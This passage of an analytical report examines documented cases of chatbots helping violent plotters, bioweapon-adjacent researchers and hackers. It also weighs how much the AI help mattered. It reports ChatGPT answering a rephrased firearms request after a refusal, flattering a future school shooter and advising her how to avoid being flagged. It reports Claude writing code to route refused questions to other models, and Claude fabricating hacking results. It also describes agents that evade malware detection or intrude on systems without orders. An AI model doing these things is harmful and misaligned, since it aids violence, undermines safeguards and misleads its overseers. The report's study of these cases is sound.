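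Without Park's shipments, Bartkus would have had to find another supplier, but if the chatbot had refused to answer, he would still have had Park's formulas, Park's visit and years of his own tests.

The chat could still have made the bomb stronger. Bartkus asked how to get the most powerful blast just before the experiments began, so the answers may have shaped what the two men tried. Blast experts told the Los Angeles Times that he appeared to have used his explosives with precision, which could reflect good advice or years of practice. Investigators could not conclusively establish that the precursor was in the bomb, so no particular answer can be traced to the explosion. The chatbot's contribution was probably small, but this is less certain than in the Las Vegas case.

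No court will settle the matter because Park died in federal custody on June 24, 2025, within weeks of his arrest (Mallin and Sarnoff, 2025, *Alleged accomplice in California fertility clinic bombing dies in federal custody*).

### Tumbler Ridge and two other school attacks

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then six people at the local secondary school, before killing herself. She had been talking to ChatGPT since at least June 2025. A Mother Jones reporter reviewed material from her extensive chat history, which shows how the chatbot helped her.

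Many of the conversations were about firearms. She asked how to test a magazine she had 3D-printed, sent ChatGPT a photo of it and came back weeks later when a part failed. ChatGPT suggested a cause and offered to work out a replacement. In December she asked which plastic to use for a rifle accessory. ChatGPT refused to help with building firearms, but answered when she sent the request again.

In exchanges unrelated to engineering, ChatGPT called the homemade magazine "super cute". It wrote stories for her about mass shootings, with an estimate of how many people an attacker might hit, and agreed with her that she was immoral, sadistic and fixated on death. After OpenAI closed her first account in June 2025, ChatGPT also advised her on how to avoid being flagged again.

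None of this was necessary for a school shooting. People who spoke anonymously to Mother Jones said she used a shotgun and a modified semi-automatic rifle. She could have killed as many people with those weapons without advice. The firearms help might have mattered if the homemade magazine worked and let her fire longer without reloading. US prosecutors cite an alleged co-conspirator's statement that she used some of her homemade or modified items in the attack. Nobody has said publicly whether the magazine was among them, or whether she ever fixed it.

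That alleged co-conspirator, who lived about 500 miles away in Washington State, makes the effect of ChatGPT's encouragement hard to assess too. According to the criminal complaint, the two talked daily on Discord, a messaging platform, for the six months before the attack. They discussed weapons, schools and shopping malls as targets, and becoming infamous. The complaint also alleges gifts of money, which ChatGPT could not have given. The accused has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, another person gave Van Rootselaar nearly everything that ChatGPT offered her, at about the same time.

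The published messages are also a selection from eight months of chats. A reporter looking for ChatGPT's role will naturally quote the worst of them, and OpenAI, which could put them in context, did not respond to the magazine's questions. The messages prove that the chatbot gave this kind of help, but it is harder to judge how much of her preparation involved it.

Two school attacks in spring 2025 involved simpler help. Mother Jones also analysed a year of ChatGPT logs from the man charged with a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University that April. He reportedly asked, among other things, when the student union was busiest, which any student on the campus could have told him. In May, a 16-year-old boy in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed three girls at his school, all of whom survived. He had reportedly used ChatGPT to help with a manifesto, which may bring an attacker attention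 but doesn't make his weapon more dangerous.

### How common are such plots?

On October 28, 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published a systematic count of violent plots in which a chatbot had supported the preparation. *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, by Thomas Renard and his co-authors, covers plots by terrorists and extremists in Europe and North America and leaves out propaganda.

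They found 12 plots involving 15 people, 11 of them since the start of 2025. The plotters used ChatGPT in eight. Six plots ended in attacks that left 12 people dead and at least 46 injured, and the authorities foiled the other six. The bombers were the only people who died in Las Vegas and Palm Springs, so counting them among the dead would noticeably overstate the number of victims in a total this small.

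Much less is known about foiled plots than about attacks. In May 2026, French police arrested a 27-year-old Tunisian man over an alleged plan to attack a museum or a Jewish site in Paris, and investigators said AI had helped him plan it, according to NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*. In late August, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal and alleged that he had used AI "in the potential planning of an attack". Neither statement includes what the suspect asked or whether the answers were any good.

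Europol counted 120 terrorist incidents in seven EU countries in 2023, according to Euro Security's *New report*: 98 completed attacks, 9 failed attempts and 13 foiled plots. ICCT's 11 recent plots fall within about 22 months, or about 6 a year. That equals 5% of the EU's yearly total, even though ICCT also covers North America and the rest of Europe.

This is only a rough comparison, because Europol's figures cover an earlier year, its definition of an incident differs from ICCT's, and neither organisation counts everything. Adding attacks in the United States, Canada and Britain to the total would push the share below 5%. But ICCT can count only plots in which somebody disclosed the use of AI, so the real share of plotters who consult chatbots could be much higher.

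Half of ICCT's plots were foiled, compared with about a ninth of Europol's incidents. I expect much of this gap exists because AI use is more likely to become public when a plot is foiled, although 12 cases are too few to tell. When police stop a plot, they usually seize the suspect's phone, and prosecutors then describe its contents in court, whereas nobody reads the chat history of an arsonist who is never caught. Plotters who use AI may also be easier to catch, because they leave a written record.

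The clustering of cases since 2025 may also reflect more plotters using chatbots, rather than more attacks. In a hypothetical example, if 200 plots occurred every year regardless of AI, and the share of plotters who consulted a chatbot rose from 1% to 20%, the number of AI-assisted plots would rise from 2 to 40 with no change in the number of attacks. More attacks overall, or deadlier ones, would be better evidence of an effect, but a list of AI cases cannot show either.

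Because of the new cases, the risk can no longer be dismissed for lack of examples, although one can still argue that the AI made little difference in them. In July 2025 LADbible reported the view of Jonathan Hall, who reviews the UK's terrorism laws, that there was only one known case of a chatbot helping to plan an attack, and that the absence of others "could suggest the whole issue is overblown". Las Vegas police had described their case six months earlier.

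Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation with UN support, keeps a wider count. According to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), its tracker includes mass violence without a terrorist motive, has no regional limit, and covers more than 30 public cases, at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The largest attack from the tracker cited in The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) is the car bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, which killed at least a dozen people. The group behind it had an "in-house engineer" who had researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube.

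The 70 deaths include everyone who died in attacks where AI played some part, however small, so the figure is an upper limit on the deaths AI caused in those cases. The engineer in Delhi had access to YouTube, and a group with an engineer does not lack technical skill.

### What kind of help did attackers get?

Sorting the cases by the kind of help makes it easier to compare them with the forecasts.

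| Kind of help | Cases | What else the attacker had |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Las Vegas | Military training |
| Weapons | Palm Springs | An alleged accomplice and years of tests |
| Weapons | Tumbler Ridge | An alleged co-conspirator |
| Weapons | Delhi | An engineer and YouTube |
| Choice of target | Tumbler Ridge | An alleged co-conspirator |
| Timing | Florida State | Familiarity with the campus |
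| Avoiding detection | Las Vegas, Tumbler Ridge | Nothing specific on record |
| Manifesto | Pirkkala | His own ability to write |
| Encouragement | Tumbler Ridge | An alleged co-conspirator |

The forecasts were mostly about different weapons from those in these cases. Amodei warned the Senate about steps in making a biological weapon that search engines and textbooks do not cover. The attackers asked about guns and conventional explosives, which those sources cover at length. The Forecasting Research Institute's study did include attack planning, but as one part of a scenario in which models also helped beginners to synthesise influenza. A chatbot's ability to say when a building is busy was predictable without a capability threshold.

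Writers on conventional terrorism made more accurate predictions. In *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, Wells (2024) expected that AI could speed up research into targets and methods, but thought its benefits to terrorists appeared overstated. Wells was writing in March 2024 about much weaker models, but the assessment still describes most of these cases well.

The thresholds fit encouragement worse than any other kind of help. Company policies that cover persuasion at all address only large-scale manipulation, which excludes a chatbot that agrees with one disturbed person for eight months. A model also doesn't have to be very capable to encourage someone. In the one case Hall knew of, Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II after conversations with a chatbot, a year before ChatGPT was released.

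### A faster search engine or a coach?

Researchers disagree about how significant these cases are. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a May 2026 article in the journal CTC Sentinel, argues that language models can make some terrorist activities more efficient and accessible, but that there is limited evidence that they significantly enhance operational capability. Broekaret and Clarke criticise analysts' habit of assuming that any destructive tactic made possible by a new technology will transform terrorism. On this view, Livelsberger used ChatGPT as he might have used Google a few years earlier, so his case is weak evidence that chatbots make attackers more capable.

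Others think that the conversation itself helps attackers. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a database of that year's plots in which attackers used AI to learn methods, create images of the planned attack and refine their tactics through personalised guidance. Violence prevention experts told Mother Jones that chatbots are far more efficient than internet searches for gathering tactical information, and that their human-like engagement can fuel troubled people's planning for violence.

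Terrorist groups used to have "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who contacted sympathisers over social media and urged them to attack. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, does not think that chatbots have replaced them, but he sees lone attackers turning to chatbots for part of what the planners did (El Mostrador, *¿Y si Al Qaeda usa la IA para organizar ataques terroristas?* ["What if Al Qaeda uses AI to organise terrorist attacks?"], 2026).

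Unlike a virtual planner, who seeks out recruits and wants the attack to happen, a chatbot only responds to questions. Van Rootselaar had to raise the subject of violence with ChatGPT herself. After that, it was available at any hour, and its replies did not become impatient.

Two recent tests could have shown how much more chatbots help attackers than a web search does, but neither settles the question. Tech Against Terrorism sent almost 2,500 prompts, based on real terrorist uses, to 27 models and judged whether the answers went beyond what an ordinary search would find. About a third of the responses were useful to an attacker. ICCT's article gives this as a third of the models, a different and more reassuring claim. According to El Mostrador, the share rose from 32% to 42% when the researchers said they were asking for research purposes.

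These figures are evidence that chatbots offer something Google does not. But the testers only judged the texts, and nobody tried to use them to plan anything. Each prompt was also a single question, so the test would not detect any advantage that comes from weeks of follow-up.

The GAO's covert test in spring 2026 did involve long conversations. Anthropic asked whether it showed any advantage over ordinary internet searches. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the investigation's scope. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) adds that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI had a point when it complained that the GAO had not clearly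 separated ChatGPT's contributions from everything else. If auditors who ran the exercise themselves cannot easily tell which parts of a plan came from the chatbot, detectives have little chance of working it out from a dead attacker's laptop.

The plans also contained mistakes that could have ruined an attack. One gave the wrong date for the target event, and others relied on inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. An attacker who trusted these plans would have done worse in those respects than one who had looked up the details, so a chatbot can hinder an attacker.

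The evidence so far suggests that chatbots served much like search engines in Las Vegas and, less clearly, in Palm Springs. Both men had practical experience, and Bartkus allegedly also had a partner. Tumbler Ridge is the strongest case for the view that chatbots coach attackers. A search engine cannot give advice on a photo of a homemade part and then help again when the part breaks. Members of a gun forum could, but they would probably have been alarmed by someone who also wanted stories about shooting schoolchildren. ChatGPT handled both kinds of request on the same account for months, and OpenAI says it found that account only after the attack.

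If the encouragement did matter, it affected a part of the earlier formula that capability tests don't measure: the number of would-be attackers. Advice about weapons raises an attacker's chance of success, but months of agreement and flattery might turn somebody who fantasises about violence into somebody who intends it. Such a person can kill with a shotgun or a kitchen knife, and a model that is bad at virology could have the same effect on them.

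## Has anyone used AI to pursue biological or chemical weapons?

As of December 2026, no biological or chemical attack on a crowd or a population is publicly known to have involved AI. The closest case is an alleged ricin plot in India, which police broke up in November 2025 before the main suspect had finished making the poison. Two Americans have also been accused of poisoning someone they knew after consulting ChatGPT. The other cases are questions people typed into chatbots and scientific work that could serve either medicine or a weapons programme.

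### Five research projects on Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic published a threat-intelligence report on malicious or suspicious users of its own service, including five biological cases. The company wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists rather than the beginners whom the forecasts worried about, and most appeared to have state backing in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

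The case that drew the most attention began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The platform's developer had arranged for requests that Claude refused to go to a competitor's model.

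WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, covers the blocked request but not what happened next. The filter stopped the grant application, but the virus project continued. Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the operator described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit the project's research materials, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

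In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models restricted this person to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and mostly clerical. The plan was at a very early stage, although the research group probably had physical samples of the virus.

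The filters blocked much less in the other three cases. In one, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, draft a complete grant application for work on relatives of the smallpox virus, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. This took about an hour, and the filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two other researchers used Claude in projects to redesign toxins, largely with stated medical aims, and the filters mostly let them work. Anthropic says it designed the filters this way because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons. It banned both researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region.

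### What Anthropic could establish about intent

All five violated Anthropic's access rules, and their research could be dangerous. But Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm, so none of these cases is established misuse.

The users' secrecy, which Anthropic treats as a warning sign, is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude, including a student who wants help with an essay. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If harmless researchers need the same disguises as dangerous ones, we can't use the disguises to tell them apart. One of the toxin researchers did something more suspicious, telling Claude to keep the identity of the toxin and viral proteins vague in official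 progress reports, though this may have been to protect unpublished work from rivals.

Anthropic replies that a competent weapons programme would look innocent. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. This is a good reason not to clear the five projects just because their paperwork mentions medicine. But it also means that no chat transcript could show they are innocent, so we can't tell from the report how many of the five, if any, are weapons programmes.

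### Hundreds of questions to ChatGPT

*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about these subjects in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate", and the instructions were reportedly simple enough for a high school student. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* instead dates the questions to the whole period since that summer, so the total may cover a year.

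Mediafax's Romanian summary of the *WSJ* investigation describes some of the exchanges. Users asked ChatGPT how to spread pathogens through the air, and one wanted to make a virus resistant to its vaccine. Another asked how to make ricin and mentioned killing his parents. ChatGPT answered all of them. Users also asked Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok about biological weapons. People familiar with the exchanges could not say whether the users were trying to make weapons or testing the chatbots.

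OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the police. It says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it notifies law enforcement when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, so it presumably decided that these users' conversations did not. That judgment is easy to understand for most of the users, but harder for the man who mentioned his parents.

### Why the same question can come from a scientist or a poisoner

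A virologist, a novelist, a safety tester and a murderer may all want to know how a toxin works or how a virus spreads, and they may ask in the same words. Safety testers sometimes also lie about who they are. MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, tests chatbots while posing as a crime writer or an ethicist. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, also posed as a crime writer to see what a chatbot would reveal about a virus. Unless the company knows about such tests, the testers' accounts look the same as that of a killer with a cover story. Some of the hundreds the Journal reported may well have been testers.

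Even a very good filter can flag mostly harmless users when few users intend harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask a chatbot about toxins or pathogens in a year and that 10 of them intend harm. The filter flags all 10, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. The company then has about 1,010 flagged users, of whom about 1% are dangerous. It could easily ban them all, but the police would need to investigate about a hundred people to find one who intended harm. If a company reports that "hundreds" of users triggered an alarm, there may therefore have been only a handful of real plotters, or none.

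More refusals would block more malicious users, but also more scientists. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's executives told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Anthropic had the same difficulty with the toxin projects, and concluded that a filter cannot reliably recognise intent in highly technical work. It wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. That would help keep out unknown users, but a government laboratory with a secret purpose might pass the check.

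### The ricin arrest in Gujarat

The suspect in the Indian case did more than ask a question. On November 7, 2025, anti-terrorism police in the state of Gujarat stopped a 35-year-old doctor from Hyderabad and found pistols and castor oil in his car. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* quotes an official close to the investigation, who said the doctor had started to make ricin but had not finished. The official did not yet know how pure the product was or how the doctor intended to use it. Police said the doctor had a handler in Afghanistan who belonged to Islamic State's Khorasan branch.

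India's National Investigation Agency took over the case in January 2026. Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026) reports that by May it had charged the doctor and two other men. IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* notes that no court has tested the charges.

The evidence for a chatbot's role is thin. Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) states that the doctor followed detailed instructions from his handler, and used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them. Indago sells software that drafts intelligence reports, and the software generated this one from Indian news stories in 20 minutes. Staff did not edit the text, and a note in the report says readers should verify its critical details. Alexe repeats the chatbot claim but takes it from Indago, so her article is not a second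 source. ThePrint's account, which relies on the police, does not mention a chatbot.

The claim may still be true, since Indago cites several Indian outlets for it and refers to the suspect's ChatGPT history. If so, ChatGPT probably made little difference. The suspect was a doctor with a handler who told him what to do, and he could also have found suppliers with a search engine. Even with all this help, he had not isolated the toxin when police, acting on a tip-off, arrested him.

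Indago also describes plans to poison water supplies and temple food, but the official who spoke to ThePrint had no details of how the group would use the ricin. Even if the group had finished making the ricin, it might have killed few people. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties.

### Two alleged poisonings

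In October 2025, police in North Carolina arrested a woman and accused her of drugging her husband's drink. According to The Independent's *Woman used ChatGPT to research deadly drugs before trying to poison husband*, an officer said in an affidavit that the woman had asked ChatGPT about combinations of prescription drugs and about plant toxins, including ricin. Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. The husband sued OpenAI that November.

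His lawsuit shows how a chatbot can misjudge a user's purpose, if its account is accurate. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that the woman presented her questions as self-protection in case her husband tried to poison her. When she asked whether an autopsy would reveal a plant poison, ChatGPT allegedly told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason". Her stated reason may have been true, since no court has found that she poisoned anybody. OpenAI says it banned her and gave information to the police.

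The other case, from April 2026, involves a virus researcher in Wisconsin. Instapundit's blog post *COVID scientist accused of using ChatGPT in alleged poisoning plot against rival* quotes a news report on the criminal complaint. He allegedly asked ChatGPT what amounts of certain laboratory chemicals were harmful, then put chemicals in a colleague's water bottle. According to the complaint, he admitted the poisoning. He already had the chemicals through his job, so ChatGPT could have contributed only the information about harmful amounts.

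He had published papers on Ebola and the virus that causes COVID-19, so he had more relevant training than almost anyone the forecasters imagined, yet he allegedly chose chemicals that were already at hand. One case involving a personal grudge is weak evidence about terrorists, but it suggests that someone skilled with viruses won't necessarily choose one as a weapon.

### How many cases reached each stage?

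Someone using AI to pursue a biological or chemical weapon has to get an answer from the AI, obtain or make the material, and then use it. Few recorded cases went beyond the first step.

| Stage | Cases on the public record |
|---|---|
| Blocked request | One described in detail: the grant application for work on a mosquito-borne virus |
| Answered request | Some of the hundreds of ChatGPT users, exact number unknown |
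| Research with a possible weapons use, intent unknown | Anthropic's five cases, including the one with the blocked application |
| Attempt to acquire or make a toxin for an attack | One alleged, in Gujarat, with a thinly documented chatbot role |
| Poisoning of an individual | Two alleged, one of which prosecutors dropped |
| Attack meant to kill many people | None |

Comparing the one plot with the hundreds of questions can't show how many people who ask go any further, because the questions come from a company's monitoring and the plot comes from Indian police work. Nobody has said whether the doctor's account was among those OpenAI flagged. The count of one attempt is also a minimum. OpenAI banned its users without telling the police, so there may have been no check on whether any of them had bought materials, and the companies' figures leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model on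 their own computer.

### Demonstrations by experts

Much of the alarm about AI and biological weapons comes from people trying to prevent such weapons. In April 2026, The New York Times published an investigation based on more than a dozen chatbot exchanges that researchers had shared. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that one chatbot told David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, how to make a known pathogen resist treatment, and added steps he had not asked about. He found its cunning "chilling". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* quotes OpenAI as saying that one example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".

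These exchanges are evidence of what the models would tell an expert. No attacker took part in them, but they can still be listed as incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that lists the same tests under the title *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Anyone who counts the entries in such a database as cases of misuse will include tests run by people warning about the danger.

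Relman's expertise also makes him an unusual user, because he can tell a sound answer from a plausible mistake. Alexe notes that experts found technical errors in one long chatbot-written protocol. A beginner might not notice such errors until an experiment failed, or even then. Finding out whether beginners can follow such advice at all requires laboratory trials, because transcripts can't show this.

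The Journal's investigation is more worrying than the Times's in one respect, because some of the people who got accurate answers may have meant to use them. In the Times's most vivid example, Esvelt asked ChatGPT in 2023 to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and it told him which raw materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a meeting at the White House. But suppliers had little reason to suspect a genetic engineer at MIT, and he stopped before the laboratory work that would have turned the pieces into a weapon.

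## Has the predicted rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks arrived?

Hacking requires no equivalent of the laboratory work at which Esvelt stopped. AI misuse is much better documented in hacking than in biology, but it took a while to appear. Writing on May 5, Murray (2025) applied Enrico Fermi's question about aliens, "Where is everybody?", to AI-enabled cybercrime. Criminals seemed to have good reason to use AI by then. Models had outscored the average person on coding tasks for three years, and for four years they had been able to draft more convincing emails than people could.

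The predicted rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks had plainly arrived by late 2026. Attackers had handed whole stages of their work to AI agents and were exploiting more software flaws than in 2025. But no cyberattack with an established AI role is publicly known to have caused close to $1 billion in losses, the level at which California and New York start to call an event catastrophic.

### Extortion and espionage with Claude

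Many of the best-documented cases again come from Anthropic. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Claude did much of the hacking, analysed the victims' finances to estimate what each could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services.

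Most of the ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid. If all 17 victims had each paid $500,000, the criminal would have made $8.5 million, less than 1% of the legal threshold for a catastrophe, although the victims would have had other losses too.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its members told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences.

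Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. This estimate doesn't measure how much less the attackers would have achieved without Claude. A well-funded state group could presumably have broken into some of the same targets with human hackers, at a higher cost or more slowly. Claude also made mistakes that a competent hacker would avoid. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

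Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes several groups working in this way. The largest espionage case involved an operator whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. His AI agents tested his malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders normally slow an attacker down by learning to recognise his tools, and this kind of rewriting could make that much less effective.

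CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says this campaign hit more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes organisations that the operator only scouted or that appeared only in his planning. Anthropic does confirm that he took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

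The criminal cases in the same report show how much faster such thefts have become. Anthropic suspects that several of the users were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them took the digital keys to more than 40 organisations' cloud accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another intrusion went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. At an airline, the intruders reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

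In these cases, AI seems to have replaced labour more than skill, so they only partly support Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". A group in the Chinese city of Changsha used Claude to search for flaws in network equipment around the clock and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. Two of its members were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Another group, ShinyHunters, was already known for large thefts.

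The best evidence for Anthropic's conclusion is the case of a lone French-speaking activist who broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, mainly European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers. The activist also built a search engine for looking up supporters of a political movement by name. Even in this case, Anthropic says little about what the activist could do before using AI.

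Hacking is one of seven kinds of misuse in Anthropic's report. The others include conventional weapons development, surveillance systems built to find and monitor dissidents, and fraud, such as a network of fake dating apps. Most of the report's nine propaganda cases reached few real people. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and most of those that Anthropic found drew little response. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached a much larger audience because it had a radio station. Anthropic's 2025 report had already described North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies.

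### What 832 banned accounts show

Individual cases can't show what most malicious users do, especially since Anthropic says it chose the most notable ones. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted 13,873 observed actions using a standard catalogue of what attackers do at each stage of an intrusion.

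Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About two-thirds (560 accounts) used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network they had broken into. The ShinyHunters cases are therefore far from typical, although they may show what more users will do later.

Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, and the share who scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score adds together how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact, so a user can score highly without having attacked anyone. The researchers warn that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, and acknowledge that Anthropic may simply have become better at detecting dangerous users.

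Guru and colleagues also state that more attackers are using AI. That is very likely true, but their sample can't establish it, because they selected accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail. The sample is better evidence that users' requests changed. In the second half of the year, users asked less often for help building malicious software and more often for help inside a victim's network.

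### When did people stop approving each attack?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on Google's Gemini models, the company's research into hackers, and investigations by Mandiant, its security firm, which victims call in after a breach. These sources give Google a wider view than Anthropic because they let it find attackers who use other companies' models.

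Google Threat Intelligence Group's reports show attackers handing more of their work to AI each time. In November 2025, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malicious software in active use that relied on AI to change its behaviour while running. By May 2026, the group had found criminals with a *zero-day* exploit, which targets a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that this was the first zero-day exploit by criminals that the group believed AI had helped to develop.

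In September, Google described an attacker who used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. But Google also said it "has not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

That changed within ten weeks, when Google Threat Intelligence Group announced on November 16 that it had found attackers who had automated both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws, with nobody approving the steps in between. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the evidence came from a server the attackers had left exposed, which held a system called exploit_agent. The system used several AI models to turn newly released security fixes into attacks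 on sites that had not yet installed them. The operator appeared to be interested mainly in French media, entertainment and education websites, and had left comments in Russian, one of which called the system a pilot.

The server also held data stolen from victims, so this was more than an experiment. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations were affected or establish that an AI-written exploit was responsible for any of the thefts. The discovery shows that somebody built and ran such a system, but not how well it worked. Google also had a reason to make the discovery sound important, because it used the announcement to promote its own AI defence product.

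Anthropic and Google have each announced a "first", a year apart, which makes it harder to see what changed. In GTG-1002's campaign, people chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, while the system on the exposed server launched its attacks without human approval. However, Anthropic's September 2026 report had already described a criminal whose agents tested and attacked live web applications unsupervised. Google said in the same month that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack. Each company sees only some of the attackers, so similar attacks may have happened before each announced first without being noticed.

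OpenAI's own agents had needed even less direction when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The operator of exploit_agent had at least built his system to attack websites, whereas no malicious user was behind the Hugging Face breach. The breach suggests that agents inside an AI company could carry out an intrusion without orders some months before Google reported that criminals had stopped approving each attack. Limited access probably explains part of this delay. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, up to August 2026.

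### Do the wider figures show a wave?

If AI has made hacking much easier, there should be signs of it outside AI developers' case files. The most useful figures are counts of the software flaws that attackers exploit. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports these counts. Google is also an AI developer, but its counts cover attacks of every kind, with or without AI.

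| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) | 2.1 times |
| Flaws exploited per month | 10.5 (2025 average) | 18 (January–August 2026 average) | 1.7 times |
| Zero-days exploited per month | 8 (2025 average) | 11 (January–August 2026 average) | 1.4 times |
| High-risk flaws exploited | 28 (all of 2025) | 75 (January–August 2026) | 4 times the monthly rate |

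The rise in zero-days is the least impressive. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* gives yearly totals of 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so the number already fluctuated before these agents existed. The 2026 average of 11 a month over eight months means about 88 in total, but 22 of those came in August. The other seven months had about 66, or 9.4 a month, which is only slightly more than the 8.3 a month of 2023. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026) quotes Google's warning that a single hacking campaign or a software maker's release schedule can sway such small monthly counts.

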